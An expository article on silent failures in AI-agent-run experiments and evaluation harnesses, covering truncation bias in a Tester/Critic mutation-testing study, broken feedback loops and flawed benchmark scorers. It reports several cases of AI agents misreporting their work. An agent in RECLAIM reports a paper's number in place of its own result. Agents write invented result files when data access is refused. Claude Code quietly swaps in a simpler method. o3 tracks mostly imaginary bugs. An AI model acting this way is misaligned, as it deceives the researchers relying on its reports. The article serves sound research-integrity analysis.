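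The survey form worked, and the responses looked normal. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the problem only on one of the last days, when it exported the data and found no condition listed for any participant. Without conditions, no later analysis could compare groups of participants.

Three of the agents had tested the form in a pilot, and Claude Opus 4.1 had analysed the three responses. It concluded that the sample was biased, because all the participants were young and had chosen "prefer not to say" for their gender. A quick check for a condition label in those three records would have revealed the problem before anyone outside the group took part. o3 spent most of the two weeks keeping a list of 26 software bugs, most or all of them imaginary. Tekofsky suspects that the agents were corrupting web links when they shortened their own memories.

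The missing labels made the fault obvious once someone looked. If the form had given everyone a default condition, or taken the label from the wrong question, the export would have looked complete and the agents could have written up a result.

### Code that ran but did the wrong thing

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 461 tasks from 51 papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, gives a rough idea of how often code that ran was still wrong. An agent received the research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. It had to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion. The best agents scored between 20% and 35% on single parts such as design or implementation, but the most any agent got entirely right, with code that ran, was 0.5% of tasks.

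The most common implementation error, with a prevalence of 39.7%, was leaving out an essential component, such as a step that filters invalid questions. Incomplete metrics (2.2%) and incomplete data preparation (1.8%) were much rarer. Misconfigured software environments (29.4%) and errors in scripts and files (23.8%) were also common, but these failures were loud rather than silent. The percentages across all categories add up to more than 100, so they are not shares of one total.

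A program usually stops when software is missing, but it may still run when a filter is missing. Kon and colleagues point out that incorrect or even mock implementations can run. They tried to run 235 programs written by the agent OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Based on their published rates, 78 ran, but only 35 of those also implemented the experiment correctly, so more than half of the programs that ran were wrong. With Amazon's Nova Pro model, 15 of 56 programs ran and none was correct. A language model judged correctness by comparing the programs with the original authors' code, so it may have marked some valid alternatives as wrong.

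The preprint *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) shows such errors in a real project. It describes four attempts to have AI agents produce a machine-learning paper, with Claude Code writing and running the experiments. Three failed.

In one of the failed attempts, the agents tested a new way to train a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. They reported that they had confirmed the hypothesis and that the new method matched the baseline. But the program had only a dummy reward signal, so its prediction error of exactly zero meant nothing. The baseline had also reached less than a tenth of its published score. A broken baseline is a condition-correlated error, because it lowers one side of the comparison and makes the other look good.

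Another attempt was meant to combine a world model with a form of tree search. Training was so slow that it completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour. Claude Code then replaced the tree search with a simpler and more familiar method. The agent that evaluated the output caught this and objected that the method's name no longer described the code. The test was also too easy to separate the methods, because neither the new method nor the baseline made any catastrophic errors.

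The fourth attempt led to a paper on detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The paper passed a code audit and was one of 48 accepted from 254 valid submissions at Agents4Science 2025, a venue that required AI systems as first authors. The agents had still overlooked degenerate output until a person intervened. Trehan and Chopra say such oversights happened because the evaluating agents relied on reports written during the experiment and did not examine the raw logs. The preprint covers only four attempts and has no controlled comparison, so it can show that these errors happen but not how often.

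### What has changed since

The models and success rates in these tests are now out of date. Luo and colleagues had to replace one of The AI Scientist-v2's default models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Anthropic had deprecated it (marked it for retirement) by August 2025. Given the completion rates that OpenAI now estimates for its own agents, we can infer little about current systems from a success rate like 0.5%.

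Better models should also fix crashes sooner than silent bugs. A better coding agent may be less likely to leave out a filter or forget to assign participants. But it cannot correct a harness that shows test scores to the selector unless someone lets it change the harness. If it also tries more methods in the same time, the best method's test score will exceed its true accuracy by a wider margin.

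## 2026: Agents working from feedback that was wrong or missing

An agent that runs experiments in sequence uses each result to choose the next experiment, so one wrong result can misdirect all the work after it. In autoresearch, a simple example by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the agent may edit only one file, the training script of a small model. It makes a change, commits it to Git (a program that stores every version of a file), trains for five minutes and reads one number, the model's loss on validation data. If the loss is the lowest so far, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else. Karpathy's own run took 48 hours and produced 20 improvements from 700 experiments.

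This feedback loop can break without an error message in at least four ways:

- The program runs with a setting that the agent did not choose, because something changed the file after the agent saved it.
- The agent reads a result that an earlier run left behind.
- An error reaches the agent as an ordinary value, such as an empty string or a success code.
- The output never reaches the agent.

### A setting that changed between saving and running

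In June 2026, O'Reilly published Vanchhit Khare's *I Let an AI Agent Run 40 Experiments While I Slept*, a first-hand account of a changed setting. Khare left an autoresearch agent running overnight on a rented GPU. Three of its 40 experiments crashed, and the agent kept nine changes and discarded 28. The loss fell by 5.9%, and memory use dropped from 44 GB to 17 GB.

But experiments 30 to 38 produced nothing worth keeping, so Khare read the logs. A linter, a tool that checks code for style and common mistakes, was running on the rented machine. Whenever the agent saved the training script, the linter changed a learning-rate setting called SCALAR_LR from 0.5 to 0.3. The agent checked the Git diff but not the file that ran. Training ran with 0.3 and finished normally, and the agent recorded the loss as the result for 0.5. It kept proposing, running and logging experiments this way until Khare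 stepped in.

The error came from the linter, which was part of the machine's setup, and not from the agent's code. The article does not explain why the linter altered a number.

According to Khare, the linter affected only the experiments after a certain point, so the agent may have compared new changes tested at a learning rate of 0.3 with a best score achieved at 0.5. This would be a condition-correlated error. If the lower rate made the loss 0.5% worse, the agent would discard a change that by itself improved the loss by 0.4%. If the linter had affected every run, the agent could still have compared the runs fairly, though all at the wrong learning rate.

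This could explain the plateau, but Khare does not report a rerun at 0.5 to confirm it. The agent kept nine changes in the other 31 experiments. At that rate, nine failures in a row would happen by chance about 5% of the time, and more often once the agent had used up the easy improvements. Khare also estimates that four hours of computing time were lost, but the 40 five-minute runs add up to only three hours and 20 minutes of training.

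### A plan that arrived empty

In another first-hand case, missing information led an AI evaluator to the wrong explanation for a failure. *A Postmortem on Autonomous LLM-as-Judge*, by 陈瀚, describes a test of three coding agents on the same task. Claude Code, using the model Claude Opus 4.6, ran the test, scored the code out of 60 and wrote a report. It gave the OpenCode agent with the MiniMax-M2.7 model 15 points and reported that this combination had produced no meaningful code. A fresh session gave the combination 16 points and concluded that MiniMax could not do the task, perhaps because it could not read external files.

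陈瀚 then told a new session to "go deeper, check the daemon logs before retrying", and it found the cause in one pass. The planning step had produced 50 KB of useful text, which the harness saved in a folder outside the project. OpenCode's sandbox allowed the agent to read only files inside the project, so the implementation step received an empty string. The post-mortem doesn't state whether a person or an agent wrote this part of the harness.

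After a one-line fix, the same combination wrote 219 lines of code and scored 18. It still came last, because its tests contained four compile errors. So the bug hardly affected the score, but it produced a false explanation. Anyone who believed the first two reports would have replaced the model instead of correcting a file path. The scoring also had a weakness, since it gave a quarter of the points to a submission with no meaningful code.

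陈瀚 argues the evaluator needed a different procedure rather than a smarter model. The evaluator must now check for empty inputs, missing context and denied file access before attributing a failure to a model. A person also reviews any verdict that contains words such as "cannot" or "incapable". Both changes are sensible, but the post-mortem does not test them. 陈瀚 also says the successful session had no hint about where to look, although the instruction had named the logs.

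### Errors that look like successes

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) examines coding agents whose instruction files contain outdated information. In some tasks, the file gave a test command that no longer found any tests. The testing program, pytest, correctly reported an error, but the agents had sent its output through another program, `tail` or `head`, to shorten it. By default, the shell reports only whether the last program in a chain succeeded, so it reported success.

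In 19 of 40 runs with outdated instructions, the first check by Anthropic's Sonnet model ran no tests. The smaller Haiku model discarded the error message in 16 of 38 runs. The researchers had planted the outdated command, but the agents wrote the code that hid the error. The agents still fixed the bugs about as often as with correct instructions, so pass rates alone would not have revealed the problem. The danger is greater in a loop that keeps every change that passes the tests, because the loop would keep every change if the test command ran no tests.

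An agent can also read an old score if a run fails before writing its own and the previous run's score file is still there. *RECLAIM* (2026), a study of whether agents can reproduce machine-learning papers, describes a related failure. The agent runs the right experiment and gets a number that misses the target, then reports a better one from the paper's files. This is closer to fabrication than to a bug, because the agent has its own result and doesn't report it.

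*Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) describes a harness that guards against some of these faults. It flags any run that ends normally but leaves no readable score in its log. It also rejects any edit that leaves the training script unchanged. Otherwise the agent might keep, and explain, a change it never made, because a second run of the same script beats the first by chance about half the time.

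### The same error delivered in different ways

An agent can take the wrong next step even after a clear error message. *Same Error, Different Recovery*, the November 2026 preprint on tool errors, covers 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. An agent should repeat a call after a dropped connection, correct it after a bad argument, and stop and tell the user if it lacks permission.

When the error message appeared in the tool's reply, as it normally does, five of the six models in the first experiment retried a call after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases. The researchers then deleted the failed call from the conversation and added a note to the user's message that described the failure and advised a retry. With this change, all six models retried every time. Because the note told them what to do, this test measured how well they followed advice, not whether they could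 diagnose the error.

Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after a permanent error in 95% of cases with the normal message, but in only 2% when the researchers deleted the failed call and put the note in its place. When they kept the failed call and added the note as a new message after it, the model stopped in every case.

They built this last form into the engine, the program that runs the model. On ToolMaze, a benchmark that makes tools fail on purpose, it raised the pass rate after explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7–8 billion parameters (95% interval 10.0 to 18.3) and by 10.5 points for larger ones (4.0 to 17.0). It made no measurable difference on another benchmark, Loud/Quiet. The engine has to recognise an error from its wording, and it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. It can't help when a tool returns a corrupted value without an error message.

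In a small trial, a coding agent had to fetch data and write a result file, but the data service refused access. With the normal error message, the agent wrote a result file in 5 of 12 runs, and the contents can only have been invented. With a note added to the message, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file.

The trial itself also had a bug. The working folders were named after the engines, and only one engine's folder names contained Korean characters. One of the two models cut off its tool calls at the first such character in 12 of 18 runs with the note and 3 of 18 without it. The other model misspelled the path in 10 of its 18 runs with the note. On tasks where the data service worked, the note appeared to lower the pass rate by 67 points. After a rerun with plain folder names, the difference was 8 points, with an interval from −50 to 25. AI tools had written the run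 scripts, but the preprint does not state who chose the folder names.

### Does the agent use its results?

Broken feedback matters only if the agent's choices depend on it. An agent that relied on general knowledge could propose sensible experiments without using its results. One way to test whether an agent uses its results is to shuffle them, so that each experiment gets the outcome of another, and see what changes.

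In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) compared how BioDiscoveryAgent performed with true and shuffled results. The agent chooses genes to switch off in search of a particular effect on cells, and it had five rounds of 128 genes each. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it found an average of 53.1 relevant genes per dataset with true results and 54.1 with shuffled ones. The true results did not help it find more genes, but this does not prove that the agent ignored them, because it may have made different choices that were no better.

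Later studies disagree on how much feedback helps. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), which covers a similar task with newer models, every language model tested did worse when the researchers removed the labels showing which genes had worked. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) reports that repeated feedback had no detectable advantage over a single recommendation in a search over protein data, but its data do not show that the two are equivalent.

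Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *REPLAYLENS*, measured both the agent's choices and their consequences. They start with a log of past actions and their scores, and change it in one of four ways:

- Outcome reassignment swaps the scores between actions.
- Pair transport moves whole entries to new positions in the log, so each action keeps its score.
- Consistent renaming gives the actions new names in both the log and the menu of choices.
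- Key-slot reassignment moves the names while the scores stay in place, so both the pairing and the position change.

An agent that relies on the scores should respond when the scores are reassigned to different actions, but not when whole entries are reordered or names are changed consistently.

In one experiment, Xu and colleagues gave 24 small debugging tasks to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each task had 12 possible patches and a log with the public test scores of four of them. The agent could run the public tests on three patches before it submitted one. The researchers compared the original log with three of the changes, running each task twice per condition, for 192 runs in total.

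| Log | First test changed | Submitted patch changed | Hidden tests passed | Utility gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 100% | – |
| Outcomes reassigned | 60.4% | 16.7% | 87.5% | −0.125 (−0.292 to 0.000) |
| Entries moved | 4.2% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Names changed | 8.3% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Utility here is the share of hidden tests that the submitted patch passes. The agent never sees these tests. The gap is

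utility gap = average over tasks of (utility with the changed log − utility with the original log)

The gap measures how much the false log harmed the final result, not how often it influenced the agent. The agent changed its first test far more often than its submission, probably because the new test results corrected some of the false impressions. The gap also doesn't measure how useful a true log was, because the agent had a log in every run. Pairs of runs in which the agent submitted the same patch add nothing to the gap, so the loss came entirely from the 16.7% of submissions that changed, which on average passed 75 percentage points fewer hidden tests. The interval reaches zero, so the evidence for harm in this experiment is weak.

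A second experiment gave much stronger evidence. The agent chose a method for training a classifier from 96 options, using eight logged results and three experiments of its own. Utility was the geometric mean of the probabilities that the classifier gave to the correct answers, which equals e^(−log loss). A classifier that gave every case a probability of 50% would score 0.5. Reassigning the logged outcomes lowered utility from 0.618 to 0.359, a difference of −0.259 (97.5% interval −0.330 to −0.190).

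The three new experiments recovered little of the performance lost to the false log. Submitting the option with the best false score, without new experiments, gave 0.342. Running three random experiments and then taking the best score on record gave 0.443, so with a false log the agent did worse than random search.

In another experiment, the team moved the scores to other actions, and GPT-6 Astra changed every decision. Average utility fell by only 0.005, because 37.5% of the changes made the result worse and 36.5% made it better.

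### Checking the loop

A researcher can check the loop by recording what actually ran, planting a change with a known effect, or shuffling the outcomes just before the agent reads them. Each check exposes different faults:

| Fault | Record what ran | Plant a change | Shuffle outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A setting changes before the run | Yes | Yes, if the planted change uses that setting | No |
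| The agent reads an old result | Yes | Yes | No |
| An error looks like a success | Yes, if the record includes every program's exit code | Yes | No |
| The output never reaches the agent | Only if the record includes what the agent received | Yes | Yes |
| The agent ignores the result | No | No | Yes |

The simplest record is a line where the training program prints the score and the settings it is using. Khare proposed a three-line check of the file's integrity before each experiment. That check would catch the linter's change only if the reference copy was made before it.

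*K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an open-source research assistant that keeps a fuller record, logging each tool call, its inputs, the files it read or wrote, and a fingerprint computed from each file's contents. It can then mark a result as current, stale or unverified. But an experiment can fail even when its record is complete. In one set of 120 trials in *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation*, every record had all its identifiers, yet the program had exited with an error every time.

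Khare could have planted a change by setting SCALAR_LR so high that training had to fail. A normal loss would then have shown that the program was not using the agent's value. To check a test command, a researcher can break the code on purpose and confirm that the tests fail. To check whether a plan reaches the next agent, they can add an unusual phrase to the plan and ask that agent to repeat it.

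The planted effect must be large compared with the random variation between runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4s, so a change that should move the result by at least 4s is a reasonable choice. The test covers only the part of the loop that the change passes through, so a planted change to the batch size would have worked normally in Khare's run and revealed nothing about the learning rate.

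Shuffling also needs a comparison with chance, because an agent may choose differently when it sees the same log twice. Xu and colleagues correct for this in the classifier experiment:

corrected change = disagreement between conditions − average disagreement between repeats within each condition

When outcomes in the log were reassigned, the agent's first experiment differed from its choice with the original log in 99.0% of comparisons. Repeats of the same condition differed 28.1% of the time on average, and correcting for this variation leaves a change of about 71 percentage points. When whole log entries were reordered, 29.2% of first choices differed, but the corrected change was 3 points. Without the correction, a researcher might have concluded that the order of the log mattered.

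Researchers should shuffle a copy of the log, because false outcomes would spoil the real search. If the agent's choices change, the feedback is influencing it but may still be wrong. Khare's agent could have passed this test while the linter was changing its learning rate.

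## Mid-2026: Outputs scored wrongly in one condition

*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, a July 2026 preprint by Jeff Otterson of Arizona State University, compared two AI models at writing software tests. A limit on output length cut off some of one model's replies, and the harness counted those replies as failures. This error made the other model seem far better, with a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶.

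### Planted bugs, a Tester and a Critic

The study used mutation testing, which measures how well a set of software tests detects bugs. The method inserts bugs into the code and checks whether the tests behave differently (Perretta, DeOrio and colleagues, *Instructor-Written Hints as Automated Test Suite Quality Feedback*, 2025). Each altered copy of the code is called a mutant. One mutant might use "less than" where the original has "less than or equal to". A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original code but fails on the altered copy. A mutant that survives every test represents a bug that the tests would miss.

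In Otterson's study, a Tester model writes a set of tests. The harness runs them and passes the surviving mutants to a Critic model, which writes more tests to kill them. This stops after four rounds, or earlier if two rounds in a row kill no new mutants. No model judges another model's work. A new test counts only if it passes twice on the original code, and the harness rejects any file it can't parse.

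The Tester was always Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The three conditions differed in the Critic:

- In the one-shot condition, there was no Critic.
- In the same-provider condition, Claude Sonnet 5 was also the Critic.
- In the cross-provider condition, the Critic was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which has a similar price.

Otterson's main hypothesis was that a Critic from another provider would kill more of the mutants that the Tester had missed. One reason to expect this is that a model may overlook the same things twice. He ran each condition once on each of five Python modules, for 15 runs.

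To compare two conditions, he used McNemar's test, which looks only at mutants that one condition killed and the other did not. If the two Critics were equally good, each of these mutants would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. When all n of them favour the same condition,

p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

In the first analysis, 217 mutants died only in the cross-provider condition and none died only in the same-provider condition, so n = 217 and the formula gives 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶.

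### How a length limit created the effect

The harness limited Claude's replies to 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) but set no limit for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude also wrote much more. Based on token totals from Otterson's second experiment, Claude averaged about 10,000 output tokens per Critic round and GPT-5.6 Terra about 2,000.

When a reply reached the limit, the harness received an incomplete test file. It rejected the file, logged a reason that seemed unrelated to length, and recorded no kills for that round. The limit also cut off some Tester replies, but the false gap between the two Critics came from the same-provider Critic's lost rounds.

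The clearest example is the module called packaging, where both of Claude's Critic rounds had stopped at exactly 16,000 tokens. Otterson raised the limit, added a check for truncated replies and ran the condition again. In the rerun, Claude killed 68 of 69 mutants, 32 more than before and the same number as GPT-5.6 Terra.

The correction invalidated four of the 15 runs. Three were the same-provider runs on packaging, attrition-risk-ml and graph-guard, but the preprint does not identify the fourth. The table shows how many mutants were killed only in the cross-provider condition. The zeros in the first analysis follow from the published total of 217, because attrition-risk-ml and packaging account for all of it.

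| Module | Mutants to kill | First analysis | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| attrition-risk-ml | 255 | 185 | No valid comparison |
| packaging | 69 | 32 | 0 |
| graph-guard | 22 | 0 | 5 |
| idna | 187 | 0 | 0 |
| rag-guard | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 217 | 5 |

The drop from 217 to 5 overstates the evidence that the limit caused the whole effect. Only packaging had a successful rerun that closed the gap, and Otterson acknowledges that chance differences between runs may have contributed. On attrition-risk-ml, which supplied 185 of the 217 mutants, four reruns failed because of a separate software problem, and Otterson excluded the module under a rule he had set before the last attempt. The original comparison on that module was invalid, and the result of a valid one is unknown.

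The corrected p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. With only five mutants to compare, even a unanimous result could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. On the other three modules, both Critics killed every mutant or all but one, so their scores could hardly differ. We therefore can't tell from the corrected result whether a Critic from another provider helps.

The first p-value would have been misleading even without the length limit. McNemar's test treats the 217 mutants as independent, but they came from only two modules, and a single rejected file can lose dozens of kills. If we count modules instead of mutants, the cross-provider Critic did better on both, which gives p = 0.5.

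The same bug also hid part of the same-provider Critic's apparent advantage over the one-shot condition. In the first analysis, 79 mutants were killed only with the same-provider Critic and 5 only in the one-shot condition. After the correction, the counts were 105 and 0. The lost rounds had weakened the same-provider condition's results here as well as in the earlier comparison, where they made the other condition look better.

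### What the automatic checks caught and missed

Otterson reports that automatic checks had already caught three other silent bugs. In his discussion, he names a crash that would have made every mutant appear to survive and a configuration error that prevented the harness from collecting newly written tests. The third may be a sandbox failure, described elsewhere in the preprint, that would have recorded every mutant as unchecked.

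The preprint contradicts itself about when the checks caught these bugs. The discussion section says they caught all three before any number reached a results file, but the methods section says the crash and the configuration error invalidated several paid runs, including two that Otterson had already counted as data.

To prevent more such bugs, Otterson added a positive control, which is a test that must kill a mutant if the sandbox is working, and a trial run that calls no model. Neither could detect truncation, because the sandbox worked normally and the cut-off replies caused no crash. Otterson had also preregistered the hypothesis, its direction and the statistical test, but the false result met every criterion.

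A reviewer of the completed analysis found the bug by asking why those particular rounds were failing. By then, all the counted runs had finished. Otterson does not name the reviewer but describes it as coming from outside the model family that produced the work, so it was presumably a model from another provider.

### A shared starting point

Another review, of the draft paper, found that the Tester had written a new set of tests for each condition, so the two Critics started with different surviving mutants. This was a design flaw, because a Critic could look better only because it started with stronger tests. In five later attempts on packaging, the Tester's tests killed between 29 and 45 of the 69 mutants. Unlike the length limit, this variation favours neither condition on average, so repeated runs would reduce its effect.

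Experiment 2 removed it by giving all conditions the same starting tests. The Tester wrote a set of tests, the harness saved it, and three continuations started from that saved copy: one with no Critic, one with Claude and one with GPT-5.6 Terra. Otterson used five sets of tests for each of four modules, leaving out attrition-risk-ml, and published the plan before writing the program that ran the experiment. The main measure was

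incremental kill rate = extra mutants killed by the Critic / mutants that survived the starting tests

| Module | Rate with Claude as Critic | GPT-5.6 Terra's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| graph-guard | 50% | 44.0 |
| idna | 99% | 1.1 |
| packaging | 77% | 19.5 |
| rag-guard | 87% | 6.7 |
| Average (95% interval) | 78.3% (59.2 to 93.5) | 17.8 (3.9 to 34.7) |

The one-shot condition adds no kills after the starting tests, so the first column is good evidence that the Critic helps on these modules. The evidence for GPT-5.6 Terra's lead is weaker, because Otterson planned that comparison as a pilot and its interval comes from resampling only four modules.

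Otterson had raised Claude's limit to 32,000 tokens, but three Critic replies still reached it and were truncated. Two were on graph-guard, and the third was on packaging, where the harness had already rejected Claude's first round for a formatting error. Claude finished the packaging run with no extra kills, while GPT-5.6 Terra killed 39 of the 40 surviving mutants. That pair of runs accounts for 39 of the 66 extra kills behind GPT-5.6 Terra's lead. Without it, the average lead falls to 12.9 points, and a stricter interval runs from 0.4 to 34.5.

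This time the harness labelled and saved the truncated replies, but it still credited them with no kills. Otterson therefore presents the result as a comparison of two complete setups, including their length limits, rather than of the two models' abilities. The best sign of a difference in ability comes from graph-guard. With three of the five starting sets, the harness accepted all of Claude's rounds, yet Claude killed only 5 of the 10 remaining mutants.

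The new check compares the length of each reply with the limit in the harness, so it doesn't cover GPT-5.6 Terra, which has no such limit. If OpenAI's servers cut off one of its replies, the harness could still record an ordinary failure. Otterson found no evidence that this had happened.

### Who wrote the harness

The preprint discloses that an AI assistant drafted the manuscript from saved results under Otterson's direction. It does not state who wrote the harness or chose the 16,000-token limit.

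An agent may well have written the harness for this study. In *Bow*, published under the GitHub name Jott2121, Otterson describes another project in which Claude agents wrote the code while he directed and checked their work. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists a Tester-and-Critic tool among the same developer's projects. But neither page identifies who wrote the harness.

The evidence for this case is one author's account of his own work, and he wrote three of the five modules. He has published the run logs and analysis scripts, so others can check his numbers.

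### Cut-off answers in other evaluations

Length limits are a particular problem for models that reason at length before they answer. According to *What Broke & Why*, a 2026 guide to post-training, the usual mistake is to copy a limit from a setup for models that answer immediately. The reasoning then uses up all the tokens, and the scorer gives the missing answer a zero. The guide recommends checking how often this happens before trusting any score.

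In one test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a model scored 51.55% with a 256-token limit, which cut off 59.2% of its outputs. A 512-token limit cut off only 3.0%, and the score rose to 92.04%.

A scorer can miss more answers from one model than from another. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) reports that on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, its scorer found no answer in 12.4% of a small model's outputs and 5.4% of a larger model's. Most of these outputs had reached the length limit.

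*The Coupling Tax* (2026) separates the accuracy of complete outputs from that of truncated ones. If r is the share of truncated outputs, then

measured accuracy = (1 − r) × accuracy when complete + r × accuracy when truncated

With a limit of 512 tokens, one model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were correct 99.0% of the time when the output was complete and 31.8% when it was truncated. If two conditions had these accuracies, but the limit truncated 5% of the outputs in one and 25% in the other, they would score 95.6% and 82.2%, a gap of 13.4 points.

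### Scoring faults in widely used benchmarks

People built the scorers for the benchmarks below, so faults of this kind can also occur in code that no agent wrote. One of these benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and has to fix the code. The scorer then runs tests from the project's original fix, which the model can't see. Three software experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024.

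In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers rechecked each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so correct fixes without a function of that name failed.
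- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. For one problem, the original fix had dealt with three bugs and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.
- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

The 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. The audit can't give a rate for the remaining 362 problems because OpenAI deliberately audited problems that o3 found difficult.

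These flaws can also create a false difference between two equally capable models. If one model's training data included the original fix, that model may use the function name the tests expect, so the scorer wrongly rejects fewer of its good fixes. OpenAI found a likely example in GPT-5.2's reasoning on a problem from the Django project. The tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for, but GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added it in about version 4.1.

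The tests can also be too lenient. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified and found that one in five supposedly correct fixes from the top 30 agents was wrong. Because the benchmark also rejects some good fixes, a model's score could be too high or too low.

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for closer examination. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while a separate group of engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

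The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be undeserved, because weak tests let incomplete fixes pass. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers most often chose weak tests as the main fault, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results from a paper's code and data, had similar problems. In December 2025, its developers announced a new score for Claude Opus 4.5 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The model had scored 42% with their standard harness and 78% with Claude Code. Nicholas Carlini, the researcher who had suggested changing the harness, also pointed out grading errors. The score rose to 95% after the developers manually marked eight answers as correct and removed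 one task that was no longer possible.

Some of the errors came from the way the developers had set the acceptable range for each answer. They ran each task three times and used the results to calculate a 95% prediction interval, which estimates where a fourth result should fall. For three runs with standard deviation s, the standard formula is

acceptable range = average ± 4.97 × s

If all three runs give exactly the same number, s is zero and the range shrinks to a single value. The scorer then rejects a correct answer that differs from it only in a late decimal place.

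The announcement reports manual grading only for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, which makes comparisons with other models unfair. The leaderboard page *Claude Code* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an automatic score of 62%. Opus 4.5 leads by 16 points when both are scored automatically, but by 33 points when only Opus is graded manually. Some of Sonnet's failures may also be grading errors. The developers suspect that strong agents expose more of these errors because they find valid methods that the scorer did not anticipate. A fair comparison would require regrading all the models by the same rules.

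### Fail-closed scoring

If an output is truncated, empty or unparsable, a fail-closed scorer gives it a separate code instead of an ordinary score, and reports how often each code occurs in each condition. An ordinary scorer can wrongly count these outputs as failures or successes. Otterson's harness counted truncated replies as failures, while the benchmark TauBench counted empty responses as successes, according to the CORE-Bench developers.

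Suppose that the parser in the arithmetic study now fails on a fifth of all outputs in the checking condition, whether their answers are right or wrong. An ordinary scorer would again report 60% and 48%, but a fail-closed scorer would produce this table for 100 outputs per condition:

| Condition | Correct | Wrong | Truncated | Empty | Unparsable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
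| Checking | 48 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The researcher can now see that all the unparsable outputs are in one condition. Once the parser works, rescoring the saved outputs gives a success rate of 60% in both conditions. If rescoring were impossible, the researcher would know only that the success rate in the checking condition was between 48% (if all 20 unparsable answers were wrong) and 68% (if they were all right). That range includes the other condition's 60%, so the data would not show that checking lowers accuracy.

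Dropping the outputs that have no score would work here, because 48 of the 80 remaining outputs are correct, which is again 60%. It works only because the parser fails equally often on right and wrong answers. Truncated outputs are more likely to come from hard problems, which need longer answers, so dropping them would make the condition look too good. Rerunning both conditions with a higher length limit is a better remedy.

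Raising the token limit doesn't always fix truncation. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) reports truncation separately for each combination of model and test category. It multiplies the share of truncated outputs by the difference in pass rate between truncated and complete outputs, to estimate how far the score would move if truncated outputs had passed as often as complete ones. Only one combination exceeded the preprint's threshold, with a possible shift of 10 points. In that case the model had got stuck producing endless accent marks, and a higher limit would only have produced more of them.

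Researchers also have to count truncated outputs separately for each condition when they decide how much truncation to accept. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* recommends keeping the truncation rate below 5%. If one condition has no truncated outputs and an equally large one has 8%, the combined rate is 4%, which is under the limit. But scoring the truncated outputs as failures could create a false gap of up to 8 percentage points between the two conditions' scores.

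## August 2026: Answers and conditions leaking into the test

Otterson's harness failed replies that might have succeeded. An information leak can do the opposite and let a model succeed where it would otherwise fail, because it has information that the experiment should have withheld. Four kinds of leak distort results in different ways:

- The answer reaches every condition. Scores rise, and differences between conditions usually shrink.
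- The answer reaches only one condition, which then looks better than it is.
- Related items fall on both sides of the split between training and test data. The model has already met part of each test item, so its score exaggerates how well it would handle new ones.
- The name or purpose of a condition reaches the model or the scorer, which then acts on what the label suggests. In medicine this is called an expectation effect, and blinding is the usual remedy.

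### How leaked answers change the scores

A leak that turns some of a model's failures into successes changes the scores the same way as a scorer that passes some bad outputs. The difference between two conditions shrinks if the leak affects the same share of failures in both, and it can reverse if the leak affects a larger share in the worse condition. In this table, the model's true success rate is 70% in condition A and 50% in condition B.

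| Failures rescued in A | Failures rescued in B | Observed scores | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 70% and 50% | 20 points |
| 50% | 50% | 85% and 75% | 10 points |
| 80% | 80% | 94% and 90% | 4 points |
| 0% | 50% | 70% and 75% | −5 points |

Agents given the same files may not all use an answer left in them. In *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), agents had to diagnose bugs in distributed systems from the code before the fix. Early workspaces still contained later versions of the code, and their folder names included the number of the original bug report, so agents could look up the fix. The researchers flagged 102 of GPT-5.4's 360 attempts (28.3%) for signs of this. After they removed the later versions, they flagged only four. With the later versions present, a model that never searched them could have scored lower than GPT-5.4 even if it was equally good at diagnosis.

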